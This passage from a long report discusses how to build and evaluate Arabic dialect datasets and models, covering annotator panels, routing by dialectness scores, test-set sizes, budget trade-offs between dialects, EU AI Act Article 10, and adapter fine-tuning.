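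Developers can train models on annotators' disagreements instead of taking a majority vote. One method uses the share of annotators who chose each label, so a label chosen by two of three annotators gets a target of two-thirds. Another trains the model to predict each annotator's label separately. Neither method clearly changed Macro-F1. Training on shares brought predictions closer to the annotators' judgments on divided comments but usually moved them further away on unanimous ones. No model reliably predicted which comments would divide people, so a platform could not yet depend on these models to select contentious comments for human review.

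### The unexplained Egyptian scores

Every language model that Bazaid and Zubiaga prompted did worst on Egyptian, although Egyptian is the most studied dialect. When its prompt included examples, GPT-5.6 Terra had a Macro-F1 0.07 lower on Egyptian than its average for Saudi and Moroccan. The gap was 0.09 to 0.17 for four models built for Arabic. For AraBERT and MARBERT, the difference could be due to chance.

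The Egyptian test set contained fewer sexist comments and fewer comments on which annotators disagreed, but these differences accounted for at most 0.03 of the gap. The Egyptian comments were also the most dialectal, though GPT-5.6 Terra was hardly more likely to misjudge the most dialectal quarter of them than the least dialectal quarter.

Three explanations remain. The Egyptian comments may have been harder, the models may understand Egyptian less well, or the three Egyptian annotators may have applied a different threshold for sexism. They labelled the fewest comments sexist, which would especially lower the scores of models that label too many comments sexist. Because each dialect had its own annotators, the study cannot separate the effect of the dialect from the effect of the people who judged it. Bazaid and Zubiaga plan to have new Egyptian annotators relabel a sample and annotators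 from the other two dialects judge some of the same comments. The second comparison would also test whether native speakers label these comments differently from speakers of other dialects, which MuDAS cannot yet show.

### Whether three people can stand for a community

For clear cases, three people are usually enough. If 95 per cent of Moroccans would call a comment sexist, a randomly chosen panel of three will reach the same verdict more than 99 per cent of the time. Contested comments are different. If a share *p* of the community would call a comment sexist, the chance that at least two of three people do so is:

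p³ + 3p²(1 − p)

When *p* is 0.6, the probability that the panel matches the community's majority is 0.65, so a three-member panel will return the minority's view about one time in three. All three members will agree in 28 per cent of cases, which makes a disputed comment look settled. A panel of 11 matches the majority only about 75 per cent of the time.

Using the same three people throughout also means that their personal standards do not average out. One Moroccan annotator labelled about a third of the comments sexist, and another labelled over half. Replacing one member could therefore shift the labels across the whole Moroccan part of the dataset. Giving each comment to a different trio would not make individual labels more reliable, but the dataset as a whole would reflect a wider range of opinion.

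Random choice is also an optimistic assumption. The MuDAS annotators were all between 20 and 31 and worked through an online platform, and each panel had two men and one woman. Abu Farha and Magdy found that women identified sarcasm better than men in every dialect, though they could not explain why with seven women and 15 men. Requirements for nationality, birthplace and residence also don't distinguish dialects within a country. Three Egyptians who meet every requirement could all be from Cairo, and could misread a Sa'idi comment much as a Moroccan might misread a Syrian one.

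## Minimal coverage requirements in annotation guidelines

A project that leaves recruitment to chance may end up with three Egyptian annotators all from Cairo, or with Moroccans labelling Syrian posts. Annotation guidelines can prevent this by stating which varieties a dataset must contain, how much of each, and who may label them. Bergman and Diab drew up eight recommendations of this kind after their Facebook experiment.

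| Recommendation | Failure it should prevent |
|---|---|
| Collect a sample that reflects how the system's users write, and refresh it periodically | The data omit a variety or a way of spelling, or miss recent events |
| Write training materials and design an interface that annotators understand | People who know the dialect misunderstand the task |
| Recruit annotators who represent the users | Outsiders' readings and standards decide the labels |
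| Test annotators' knowledge of the variety and its context | People overestimate how well they know a dialect |
| Route each item to a queue for its variety | Qualified annotators receive posts they cannot judge |
| Let annotators skip or re-route items | The router's mistakes turn into wrong labels |
| Check the labels and audit the data for bias | Wrong labels distort the trained model and hide its errors in testing |
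| Support annotators' well-being | Disturbing material harms the people who label it |

Bergman and Diab admit that some of this may seem obvious, but it is easy to follow only in part. They advise sampling across users' spelling systems as well as their dialects, yet their own study used only posts in Arabic script. They tested drafts of the training materials on some of the annotators and translated parts into the varieties. One change was to replace the abbreviation "MSA" in the questions with the Arabic word, *fusha*.

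Proficiency tests matter because most Arabs have picked up some Egyptian from films and television and may think they know it better than they do. Many ready-made Arabic tests cover only MSA, so a candidate could get full marks and still misread a Yemeni post. Bergman and Diab would use such tests only as a supplement. They would also test annotators' English if the instructions are in English.

Re-routing catches only the errors that annotators notice. A team could find the others by hiding known false cognates among the ordinary items and checking the answers.

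Measures to protect annotators' well-being also affect how a team should design the skip button. The people who wrote the prompts for ArabicDialectSafety, the dataset by Zaghouani and colleagues, worked in limited sessions and could skip a prompt, pause or withdraw without giving a reason. If one button means both "this upsets me" and "this is not my dialect", distressing posts will look like posts sent to the wrong annotator.

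### What "minimal" means

Bergman and Diab call these minimal representation requirements because they cover only language, and only at the broadest level. They leave out gender, religion and political views, which also affect how people write and judge text. For Arabic, Bergman and Diab consider separate queues for at least the six regional groups "generally essential", and recommend finer divisions where a task depends on local politics or social values.

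They also describe the guidelines as "north stars" for teams that may lack the money to follow them fully. Allowing teams to fall short weakens the guidelines as a minimum. To address this, they say that a team unable to label a variety properly should stop claiming to cover it.

The recommendations give no minimum number of items or annotators for each variety, and no passing score for a proficiency test. The Facebook study does not supply a standard either. It measured agreement between experts on 975 Iraqi items but only 91 Saudi ones, and a figure based on 91 items could be off by six to ten percentage points.

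Researchers disagree on which dialect groups belong in the minimum. Zaghouani says tests of Arabic language models must cover at least Gulf, Levantine, Egyptian, Maghrebi and Sudanese. Bergman and Diab do not separate Sudanese from Egyptian, but they include Iraqi and Yemeni, which Zaghouani leaves out.

### Whether six groups are the right number

The main argument for separate queues, rather than a single pool of "Arabic" annotators, is that speakers of distant dialects often do not understand one another.

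The same argument counts against stopping at six. Bergman and Diab warn against assuming that someone who speaks one dialect can label a neighbouring one. A single Maghrebi queue would let a Tunisian label Algerian posts, which they say Tunisians often cannot understand. A regional minimum that treats "Levantine" as one group would also permit what happened in ArabicDialectSafety, where the Syrian team also wrote the Palestinian prompts. The classifier's 98 per cent accuracy on those prompts may therefore partly reflect how Syrians write Palestinian Arabic.

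However, many written sentences are natural in several regions, so rigid queues waste scarce annotators. The overlap reported in *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP* suggests which queues a team could merge. Most of the tweets that were natural in exactly three of its five regions, 61 in all, were natural in the Gulf, the Levant and Yemen. Another 46 were natural only in the Gulf and the Levant. The study also questions whether Yemen should be a separate region.

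But the annotators in that study judged only whether someone from their country could have written a tweet, and did not explain what it meant. A false cognate can sound natural in two dialects and mean something different in each, so annotators from different dialects can safely share fewer posts than the overlap suggests. Researchers could measure how often this happens by asking speakers of both dialects to paraphrase the overlapping tweets in MSA and counting how often the paraphrases differ.

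Annotators also need a way to mark a sentence as natural in several dialects. Some earlier projects offered a "general" label for such sentences. In one of them, some annotators chose it when they could not identify the dialect, and others labeled shared sentences as their own dialect. Guidelines should offer "natural in several dialects" and "I can't tell" as separate answers.

Even one label per country can be too coarse, as the Sa'idi case shows. *Jais 2* describes Egyptian Arabic as a single dialect with over 100 million native speakers and mentions an earlier Egyptian training set of 1.85 million instructions. A set that large could meet a numerical minimum for "Egyptian" without containing any Sa'idi.

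Not every project may need a Sa'idi queue. Mohamed Eida and colleagues measured mostly small losses in accuracy and did not test whether Cairenes misread Sa'idi posts. Dividing a country by dialect also requires up-to-date knowledge of its dialects. Eida and colleagues took their list of Sa'idi features from surveys several decades old and had to check it against recent recordings, because some forms might have fallen out of use. Young native speakers could fail a proficiency test based only on the old surveys.

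Bergman and Diab acknowledge that there is no natural point at which to stop dividing languages into smaller varieties. A pilot could settle where to stop for a particular task. For example, people from Cairo and Upper Egypt would label the same 200 Sa'idi posts. If the Cairenes agreed with the Sa'idi speakers about as often as the Sa'idi speakers agreed with one another, one annotation queue would be enough. The same test could show whether Tunisians can label Algerian posts, or whether Jordanians can label Palestinian ones.

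### Dialectness scores as a routing tool

A team can save native speakers' time by giving them only the sentences that need them. Keleg and colleagues recommend using ALDi scores to choose these sentences. Low-scoring sentences can go to any Arabic speaker, while high-scoring ones should be the first to go to native speakers of their dialect. High-scoring sentences also contain more dialect features, so a dialect-identification program is more likely to send them to speakers of the right dialect.

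How much labelling native speakers would be spared depends on the source of the text. In a collection of comments deleted from Al Jazeera's website, about 63 per cent scored below 0.1, compared with 10 per cent in a collection from YouTube. With a threshold of 0.1, native speakers would have to label about 3,700 of every 10,000 Al Jazeera comments and 9,000 of every 10,000 YouTube comments.

Keleg and colleagues expect sentences below 0.1 to be MSA, but do not define a "high" score. The model's typical error is 0.18, so a sentence that scores 0.1 could really be closer to 0.3. In *Revisiting Common Assumptions about Arabic Dialects in NLP*, tweets below 0.2 were generally natural in most of the 11 countries, while those between 0.2 and 0.4 varied widely. A team could set its own threshold as follows:

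1. Score every item and sort the items into bands, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2.
2. Have native speakers and outsiders label 100 items from each band.
3. Find the lowest band in which outsiders match native speakers clearly less often than native speakers match one another.
4. Send items in that band and above to native speakers, and the rest to any trained annotator.
5. Send items that contain a known false cognate to speakers of the writer's dialect, whatever the score.

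The last step is necessary because some false cognates look like MSA. The words in the Levantine wish for good health also exist in MSA, so the phrase may get a low score and be assigned to a Moroccan annotator. The whole procedure is untested. Keleg and colleagues measured agreement between annotators, but did not compare the labels that different routing rules would produce.

### How many test items each variety needs

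Standard statistics can supply some of the numbers missing from the recommendations. To estimate a system's accuracy in one variety, the number of test items needed is:

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / E²

Here *p* is the expected accuracy, *E* is the acceptable margin of error, and 1.96 corresponds to 95 per cent confidence. If accuracy is likely to be about 85 per cent and a margin of five points is acceptable:

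n = 3.84 × 0.85 × 0.15 / 0.05² = 196

A margin of three points requires 545 items.

Showing that a system does worse in one dialect than in another takes more data, because both scores are uncertain. With accuracies of *p₁* and *p₂*, each variety needs:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 0.84 gives the test 80 per cent power, so it will detect a real difference of the chosen size four times out of five. Detecting a fall from 95 to 90 per cent takes about 430 items in each variety. Using matched versions of the same items can reduce this number. If the system gets 6 per cent of items right only in the first variety and 1 per cent right only in the second, about 220 pairs are enough.

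ArabicDialectSafety has 193 Algerian test items, almost exactly the number needed for a five-point margin of error. The classifier scored 96 per cent on them, which is consistent with a true accuracy of about 92 to 98 per cent. But if its true accuracy were 95 per cent in one variety and 90 per cent in another, testing it on 193 items in each would reveal the difference slightly less than half the time. Comparing the Algerian items with the 2,328 MSA items raises the chance to about 60 per cent, and having about 300 Algerian items would raise it to 80 per cent. ArabicDialectSafety told its writers to stop when they felt they had covered the main types of question, then set aside a fifth of the prompts for testing, so the number 193 was not chosen by calculation.

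A dialect's total can also look adequate when some categories contain few items. Only 199 of the 984 Algerian prompts are safe, so the test set contains about 40 safe ones. If the classifier's true rate of wrongly flagging safe Algerian prompts were 10 per cent, a sample of 40 could plausibly give an estimate of 3 per cent or 18 per cent. That rate determines how many harmless posts a platform deletes, so a moderation dataset needs a minimum for benign posts as well as for each variety. Hate speech has even fewer items, about 18 in the Algerian test set.

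These formulas assume that the items are independent, but posts by the same person tend to resemble one another. The usual correction is:

effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1) × r]

Here *m* is the number of posts per writer, and *r* measures how alike one writer's posts are, from 0 to 1. If 20 people write ten posts each and *r* is 0.1, the 200 posts give about as much information as 105 independent posts. Small teams wrote the prompts in ArabicDialectSafety, so its results are probably less certain than you would expect from the number of items.

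Dividing Arabic into more varieties increases the number of test items needed. At 196 items per variety, a test of the six regional groups needs 1,176 items, and a test of 22 countries needs 4,312.

To find out how much training data a system needs, developers have to train it on different amounts and see where the improvement levels off, because the formulas do not show this. ADI-20, the speech collection by Elleuch and colleagues, has a minimum of 53 hours per dialect, but only because that was how much Yemeni speech was already available.

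### A sample clause

Suppose a platform wants to test a hate-speech filter for users in Morocco, Egypt and Jordan. Its guidelines might include this clause:

1. The dataset serves Moroccan, Cairene, Sa'idi and Jordanian Arabic, in Arabic script and in Arabizi.
2. For each variety, the test set contains at least 430 benign and 200 hateful posts, with no more than three by any one writer. The team reports how many are natural in only one of the four varieties.
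3. At least six people who grew up speaking a variety label its test posts. Three of them, chosen at random, label each post, and the team keeps all three labels.
4. Before starting, each annotator labels 40 posts in the variety, including sarcasm and false cognates, and must match the agreed answer on at least 36.
5. In the training set, posts below the dialectness threshold may go to annotators of any of the four varieties, unless they contain a listed false cognate. All other posts go to native speakers.
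6. Annotators skip posts they do not understand and state whether the post is in another variety or simply unclear. After two skips, a panel with one speaker of each variety decides where the post belongs. If the panel cannot place it, the team removes it and publishes the number removed, by country.
7. For each variety, the team reports the share of benign posts flagged and the share of hateful posts missed, with margins of error. It does not publish an overall score without these figures.
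8. The dataset serves no other variety. Nobody may cite it as evidence that a system works in "Arabic".

The minimum of 430 benign posts would let the team detect a difference between varieties if the filter wrongly flags 5 per cent of posts in one and 10 per cent in another. The 200 hateful posts would let it estimate the share of hateful posts the filter catches to within about five percentage points, if that share is around 85 per cent. With this pass mark, a candidate who reads 95 per cent of such posts correctly will pass about 95 per cent of the time, while one who reads 75 per cent correctly will pass less than 2 per cent of the time.

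In total, the test set requires 2,520 posts, 7,560 labels and 24 annotators. Finding the hateful posts may be the hardest part. If 2 per cent of posts are hateful, the team would have to read about 10,000 posts in each variety to find 200. It could search among posts that users have reported, but it would miss abuse that nobody reports. The test set would also contain a far higher share of hateful posts than the platform does, so the clause requires separate error rates for benign and hateful posts.

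Removing posts whose dialect nobody can identify makes the test easier than real use. Publishing the number removed shows readers where this problem is worst, though it does not solve it. For example, if the team removed 2 per cent of the Moroccan posts and 20 per cent of the Egyptian ones, the Egyptian scores would deserve less trust.

### Data statements and datasheets

Zaghouani recommends two standard formats for describing Arabic datasets. Bender and Friedman proposed the first, data statements, in 2018 for language data. A data statement describes the language variety, the people who produced the text and the people who labelled it. Gebru and colleagues' datasheets, published in 2021, suit any kind of dataset. They cover more of a dataset's history, including why it was created and who maintains it, but give less attention to dialect.

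A data statement is better for recording that the "Egyptian" posts came from Cairo, and a datasheet is better for stating when the team will update the dataset. Neither format sets a minimum amount of data for each dialect, so a dataset with only ten Yemeni posts could still have a complete and accurate data statement.

Zaghouani would add a summary of the annotators' backgrounds to the datasheet and publish each annotator's labels alongside the combined labels. With only three annotators per dialect, however, details such as age and home town could identify them. Bergman and Diab did not name all the experts in their study because of fears for the experts' safety. A team can reduce the risk by publishing age ranges and regions instead.

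Documentation also goes out of date. Zaghouani suggests a two-day review every two or three years, where the annotation team and at least one outsider check whether the guidelines and the choice of dialects still make sense. Zaghouani says such reviews are cheap but almost never happen.

A list of what a dataset leaves out is useful only if it is complete. Zaghouani and colleagues name major dialects missing from ArabicDialectSafety but do not mention Iraqi, which is also missing. The sample clause avoids this problem by listing the varieties the dataset serves and excluding all others.

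### Article 10 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act contains a similar duty for systems it classes as high-risk. According to the amended text on the European Commission's *Article 10* page, the data used to train and test these systems must be "sufficiently representative" for their purpose, have suitable statistical properties for the people on whom the system will be used, and reflect the place and setting of use. Developers must also identify gaps in the data that would prevent compliance and work out how to fill them.

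Article 10 does not mention language or dialect and gives no numbers. A regulator could reasonably conclude that a system for Moroccan users needs Moroccan data, since dialect is part of the setting in which people use the system, but a developer could reply that general Arabic data are "sufficiently" representative. Technical standards may eventually settle what "sufficiently" requires, because systems that follow the official standards are presumed to comply with the law. But the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026, reports that only one of the standards for high-risk systems, the one on quality management, was ready.

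The duty does not apply yet either. After a postponement in 2026, the rules for high-risk systems start on 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the Annex III areas are biometrics, critical infrastructure, employment, education, essential services, law enforcement, migration and justice. Article 10 could therefore cover software that transcribes and scores job interviews, but it would not normally cover the filter in the sample clause, because content moderation is not a listed area.

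Germany's dialect-recognition software for asylum cases would probably fall under the high-risk category for migration. The government calls the result only a hint, but Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the European Commission's draft guidelines, human involvement does not by itself take a system out of the high-risk category. If Article 10 applied, the migration office would find it hard to defend using the software on Sudanese and Yemeni applicants without a model for either dialect.

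## Choosing what to cover when money and speakers are limited

Few teams can afford enough native speakers for every dialect, so most must choose between labelling many dialects badly and labelling a few well. Bergman and Diab advise putting annotation quality before breadth, and narrowing the system's purpose if resources fall short. A team that set out to build a hate-speech filter for "Arabic" might instead build one for Moroccan and Egyptian.

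One reason is that bad labels are worth less than they seem. In a task with two possible answers, such as hateful or benign, a rough rule for random mistakes is:

useful labels ≈ labels × (1 − 2 × share wrong)²

If one label in five is wrong, 10,000 labels are about as useful for training a system as 3,600 correct ones. If one in 20 is wrong, they are about as useful as 8,100. The less accurate annotators therefore save money only if they cost less than half as much per label. Misreadings that annotators share are worse than random ones, because buying more labels only repeats them.

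### Whether narrowing excludes the same people again

Teams with limited money and speakers may drop the dialects with the fewest trained annotators and the least existing data. Speakers of those dialects already get the worst service. Each team may have a good reason for leaving out Yemeni, but if every team does so, the next project will have no Yemeni data to build on.

Defenders of narrowing coverage can reply that a declared limit does less damage than unreliable service. A Yemeni who knows that a dictation app cannot handle Yemeni Arabic can type instead. Someone who believes that the app handles "Arabic" discovers the limit through its mistakes, perhaps after a bank has acted on one. Admitting the gap also shows funders where work is needed, which a token Yemeni label would hide.

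This reply works only if people can avoid the system. Suppose the filter's documentation lists Moroccan and Egyptian, but the platform runs it on every Arabic post. Yemenis' posts then go through a filter that nobody has tested on their dialect, and declaring the limit protects the developer from blame but does not help the Yemenis. Sudanese and Yemeni asylum seekers in Germany faced a similar problem with the migration office's dialect software, and could not choose another test.

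To enforce the limit, the platform would have to identify posts in other dialects and send them to people who can read them. That also costs money, and the identification program will make mistakes. Exempting Yemeni posts from the filter without this human review would prevent wrongful removals but leave Yemenis with less protection from abuse, so narrowing the filter's coverage can be the least harmful choice and still serve some people worse.

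### A budget for two dialects

An example with invented figures shows what is at stake in dividing a budget. A team can buy 10,000 labels for a filter. Dialect A accounts for 80 per cent of its users and dialect B for 20 per cent. The error rate in each dialect falls as the team buys more labels in it:

error = c / √n

Here *n* is the number of labels in the dialect and *c* measures how hard the dialect is for the system. If *c* is 5 for A and 10 for B, perhaps because the pretraining data contained less of B, then B needs four times as many labels as A to reach the same error rate. Halving the error in either dialect also takes four times as many labels, so early labels help much more than later ones.

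To get the lowest average error, the team has to minimise:

0.8 × 5/√n_A + 0.2 × 10/√n_B, where n_A + n_B = 10,000

At the best split, moving one label from A to B would raise A's contribution to the average by as much as it lowered B's. This happens when each dialect's number of labels is proportional to (share of users × c)^(2/3), which is 4^(2/3), or 2.52, for A and 2^(2/3), or 1.59, for B. A therefore gets 6,135 labels and B gets 3,865.

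To minimize the higher of the two error rates, the team moves labels to the dialect with that rate until both rates are equal. With error rates of 5/√n_A and 10/√n_B, this gives B four times as many labels as A.

| Rule | Labels for A | Labels for B | Error in A | Error in B | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| In proportion to users | 8,000 | 2,000 | 5.6% | 22.4% | 8.9% |
| Lowest average error | 6,135 | 3,865 | 6.4% | 16.1% | 8.3% |
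| Equal split | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.1% | 14.1% | 8.5% |
| No error above 12.5% | 3,600 | 6,400 | 8.3% | 12.5% | 9.2% |
| Lowest worst error | 2,000 | 8,000 | 11.2% | 11.2% | 11.2% |

Dividing the labels in proportion to users gives B a very high error rate and does not minimize the average error, although it sounds fair. An equal split raises the average error less than a fifth of a point above the minimum and lowers B's error by two points.

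### Which rule is fair

The case for the lowest average is that it counts every mistake equally. If 80,000 of 100,000 posts are in A, it leads to about 8,320 mistakes, compared with 11,180 under the rule that equalises the error rates. Equalising them spares B's speakers 981 mistakes but causes 3,837 more for A's speakers. A harmless post matters to its writer in either dialect, and A's speakers don't deserve less protection just because there are more of them.

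However, minimising the average error gives a dialect fewer labels as its share of users falls. If B had 2 per cent of the users, it would get about 1,060 labels and have an error rate of 31 per cent. That share may depend on how well the technology has served B's speakers in the past. If they leave a platform because it misreads their dialect, B will get even fewer labels in the next calculation.

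Scarce annotators make this worse. Suppose a label in B costs twice as much because its speakers are hard to find. With the same budget, the lowest-average rule now allots 5,575 labels to A and 2,212 to B. A's error rises only from 6.4 to 6.7 per cent, while B's rises from 16.1 to 21.3 per cent, so most of the added error falls on B's speakers.

The case for minimising the worst error is that nobody should get a less reliable decision because they belong to a small group. It is strongest for systems that people cannot avoid, such as software used by police or migration officials. The rule resembles the philosopher John Rawls's principle that inequalities are acceptable only if they benefit the worst off, although Rawls meant it for a society's basic institutions, not one product's budget.

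Its weakness is that one very difficult dialect can use up nearly all the money. If we added a dialect C with a *c* of 30 and only 1 per cent of the users, it would get about 8,780 of the 10,000 labels, and the error rate would be 32 per cent for everybody.

A floor is a compromise between minimising the average error and equalising error rates across dialects. The team sets the highest error rate it will accept in any dialect, buys enough labels to meet it, and spends the rest of the money where it reduces the average most. With a limit of 12.5 per cent, B needs (10 / 0.125)² = 6,400 labels. Compared with the lowest-average split, this prevents 717 mistakes for B's speakers and adds 1,560 for A's, or about two for every one prevented. Equalising the error rates would prevent another 264 mistakes for B's speakers and add 2,278 more for A's, almost nine for every one prevented.

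Choosing a floor still means judging how much priority B deserves. The 12.5 per cent limit gives the lowest total harm if a mistake in B is nearly five times as bad as one in A. Equal error rates give the lowest total harm only if a mistake in B is 16 times as bad. A factor of five may be reasonable if B's speakers cannot appeal and A's can, but a factor of 16 is hard to defend for an ordinary spam filter.

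A floor also shows when to follow Bergman and Diab's advice to narrow coverage. An error limit of 10 per cent would take 2,500 labels in A and 10,000 in B, or 12,500 in total, and the team can afford only 10,000. It must then either find more money or leave B out and not use the filter on B's posts. Dropping B merely to improve A would achieve little, since using all 10,000 labels on A lowers its error only from 6.4 to 5.0 per cent. Dropping B would save more if the team also had to pay to recruit, test and train B's annotators before labelling began.

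The team won't know *c* in advance, but it could estimate it by labelling a few hundred items in each dialect and measuring how quickly errors fall, provided it has enough test items. Errors will also level off at some point instead of falling towards zero. The formula also treats the dialects as unrelated. If five labels in A improved the system's performance on B as much as one label in B, B's error under the lowest-average split would be 14.0 per cent instead of 16.1.

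### Borrowing from MSA and nearby dialects

How well one variety can substitute for another depends on the pair. *From FusHa to Folk*, a study from Maastricht University, tested 13 Arabic models that analyse text but do not write it. Three were general, and ten had been trained on a single dialect. The researchers froze each model and trained a simple classifier on its internal representations to recognise sentiment, parts of speech, or names of people and places. Because the classifier is simple, it can do well only if the model already represents the information needed for the task.

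The model trained only on MSA often did well on dialect, and sometimes beat a model built for that dialect. Dialect-specific models were consistently better only when they were trained on a lot of text. The largest Saudi model was trained on 2.7 billion tokens and the largest Egyptian one on just over a billion, while the Omani, Lebanese and Jordanian models had fewer than 4 million each. For a dialect with that little text, building a separate model may be a waste of money.

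Geographic distance partly explained why MSA helped with some dialects more than others. MSA has no home region, so the researchers measured from Yemen, because some linguists consider Yemeni Arabic close to Classical Arabic. Other studies put Palestinian or Omani Arabic closest to MSA, and measuring from somewhere else could change the result. An earlier analysis of the MADAR corpus found the dialect of Muscat, in Oman, among the closest to MSA and that of Sfax, in Tunisia, among the most distant. A team short of money could therefore rely on MSA more safely for Oman than for Tunisia.

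This approach reduces the need for raw dialect text but not for annotation, because the simple classifiers learned each task from labelled dialect sentences even when the underlying model had seen only MSA. In the naming task for Riyadh and Muscat, the answers came from a program closely related to one of the models under test, which could have made that model look better than it was.

Zaghouani is less hopeful about MSA and concludes that each dialect needs its own resources, built from scratch. The Maastricht results suggest that this conclusion is too strong for tasks such as sentiment analysis. It may be right for chatbots, since recognising that a Tunisian comment is angry takes much less knowledge of Tunisian than writing a natural reply.

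Data from neighbouring dialects also helps. The best evidence is that Sada-ASR had low error rates in Omani and Qatari despite very little training audio in either. Sallouh and colleagues found that the models they examined most often confused neighbouring cities, such as Rabat with Fes and Tunis with Sfax, so text from Fes is likely to help a system with Rabat. But because the dialects are so close, the system can easily write one when the user wants the other, and false cognates can still cause errors.

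### Light fine-tuning

A team can also fine-tune an existing model, which means continuing its training on a small amount of dialect data. AMIYA, a 2026 shared task, invited research teams to improve how language models handle five dialects. Alali and Issam (2026), in *Maastricht University at AMIYA*, adapted an 8-billion-parameter version of Jais 2 to Moroccan, Syrian and Saudi Arabic. They left the original model unchanged and trained small sets of extra weights, called adapters, which takes far less computing power than retraining the whole model.

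For Moroccan, they proceeded as follows:

1. They trained one adapter on 10,000 Moroccan sentences, to teach the model how the dialect looks.
2. They trained another on 10,000 Moroccan sentences paired with English, to teach it what the dialect means.
3. They merged the two adapters.
4. For each prompt, they had the model write 20 replies and kept the one with the highest ADI2, the score from *AL-QASIDA* that multiplies dialectness by the probability of the right country.

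The table's translation score, chrF++, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how many short sequences of characters and words a translation shares with a human translation.

| Version | ADI2 | chrF++ |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.18 | 0.31 |
| Moroccan sentences only | 0.44 | 0.33 |
| Translation pairs only | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| Both adapters merged | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| Merged, best of 20 replies | 0.51 | 0.40 |

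Merging the adapters doubled the dialect score and improved translation, both large gains for so little text. The last step is less convincing because it selected replies using the same score that was then used to evaluate them. It also made the system several times slower.

The final system's human ratings were less favorable than its automatic score. It had the highest ADI2 of any entry for Syrian and Saudi, but its average human ratings for adequacy were only 1.15 and 1.12, compared with 1.97 for Moroccan. Alali and Issam do not give the scale. If it starts at 1, as such scales often do, the Syrian and Saudi output was rated close to the bottom. Saudi also had a higher ADI2 than Syrian but lower human ratings for both adequacy and fluency.

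After the same treatment, another model, Llama 3.2, scored much higher than Jais 2 for Syrian dialect (0.78 against 0.33) but much lower for translation (0.14 against 0.43). It had apparently learned to produce Syrian dialect without conveying what the English meant.

More data did not always give better results either. The Syrian adapter had 120,600 translation pairs and the Moroccan one 10,000, yet the raters preferred the Moroccan output. With only 1,000 Saudi pairs, translation from Saudi into English scored 0.03 out of 100, while the other two dialects scored about 50. Light fine-tuning can make a model use a dialect it partly knows, but a team needs native speakers to check whether the result makes sense.

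### Synthetic dialect text

When natural text runs out, developers can use a language model to generate more. *Jais 3* describes a very large collection of dialect conversations translated from English. Two models, GLM-5 and Jais 2, each translated the conversations, and a language model then scored both versions from 1 to 4 for dialect, meaning and naturalness. Including the English originals, the resulting collection has 26.9 billion tokens, almost as many as the 28.4 billion tokens of natural Arabic web text in the same training stage.

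Synthetic text costs little to produce once a model can write the dialect, so it is most useful for dialects that already have data. The *Jais 3* team turned English web pages into 25.1 billion tokens of Arabizi in Gulf, Egyptian, Levantine and Moroccan Arabic, but did not list Iraqi, Yemeni or Sudanese Arabizi. A model that favours Cairene will tend to write Cairene when a developer asks for Egyptian, so adding synthetic text to a collection could shrink Sa'idi's share even further.

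Generated text can also link dialects to particular uses. The team had a model rewrite web passages in formal, simplified and humorous styles, and about 88 per cent of the humorous text was dialectal. If a system learns dialect mainly from jokes, it may avoid dialect in serious answers. The other dialect conversations should reduce this risk, which a count of dialect tokens would not reveal.

Developers may be able to find more natural text at almost no cost by checking what their filters remove. The Jais team found that its list of offensive words matched parts of harmless words, including *zabun* ("customer"). Correcting the list recovered 76 per cent of the dialect documents it had removed. The team's standard filter had also discarded 12 per cent of the synthetic dialect conversations, but adjusting the rules for that collection reduced this to less than 1 per cent.

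Teams can combine these methods. For a simple classifier, it makes sense to start from an MSA or multi-dialect model and spend the money on dialect labels. A chatbot also needs examples of people writing or speaking the dialect. Synthetic text can provide more data in either case, but unless a native speaker checks the output, nobody will know which errors the system has learned.

### One broad model or several dialect-specific ones

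Two releases from Abu Dhabi in October 2026 differ in how many dialects they aim to cover. Jais 3, a set of six open models, is meant to handle MSA and all the major dialects, while Falcon-Emirati, from the Technology Innovation Institute, concentrates on one dialect.

According to Emarat Al Youm's *«جيس 3».. منظومة ذكاء اصطناعي للكلام والكتابة والوكلاء بـ «العربية»* (2026), Jais 3 includes a speech model that transcribes MSA and the dialects of 19 countries, and can handle speakers who switch into English or French. The developers claim, based on their own evaluations, that their small and medium-sized language models outperform comparable open ones. They also report that Jais 3 scores 9 to 35 points higher on average in Arabic than the models it was built on. An average over many Arabic tests could rise by that much with no improvement in Yemeni, so the gain is weak evidence that the models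 serve the dialects evenly.

In *Falcon-Emirati*, Alsuwaidi (2026) describes the other model as having learned the dialect, the culture and the nuance. It has 7 billion parameters, and its developers designed it to understand Emirati vocabulary, idioms and cultural context, according to Al-Ittihad's *"الابتكار التكنولوجي" يطلق "فالكون إماراتي" ونماذج ذكاء اصطناعي عربية* (2026). These are the developers' descriptions of their aims, not evidence that the model meets them.

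One reason to want such a model was that the same institute's earlier, broader Arabic model was weak on dialect variation, according to the institute's *Introducing Falcon-H1-Arabic*. In ArabCulture-Dialogue, Emirati was also among the hardest dialects for models to write, according to Middle East AI News' *MBZUAI builds first cultural benchmark for Arabic AI*. Models seem to have less trouble understanding Emirati, since the open models in *DialectalArabicMMLU* did better in it than in any other dialect.

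The main technical argument for separate models is interference, which occurs when learning one dialect makes a model worse at another. *From FusHa to Folk* found signs of it in models trained on all the dialects. The MSA-only model also did better on MSA text than the two trained on several varieties. But these models are far smaller than Jais 3, whose largest version has 375 billion parameters. A larger model may have enough capacity to learn many dialects without one displacing another, though the Maastricht experiments did not test this.

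Keeping a model broad takes up part of its training, even when the model is large. In Jais 3's main stage of extra Arabic training, a quarter of the text came from the original model's training data, to stop it from forgetting English, reasoning and other skills. But a broad model suits people who mix varieties in one conversation, and speakers of a dialect with little data benefit from whatever it shares with neighbouring dialects.

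The source of funding for separate dialect models matters as much as how well they work. The United Arab Emirates has far fewer native dialect speakers than Sudan or Yemen, but much more money for AI research. If every dialect needed its own model, the order in which dialects were covered would depend on national wealth, not on the number of speakers or how badly current systems serve them.

As a compromise, a developer can maintain one broad model and add a small set of weights, called an adapter, for each dialect, as Alali and Issam did. This spreads the main cost over all speakers, and a Yemeni team could train an adapter without building a model. The product must then choose the right adapter. Letting users pick their dialect from a list would avoid the errors of automatic identification, at least in an assistant or a dictation app.

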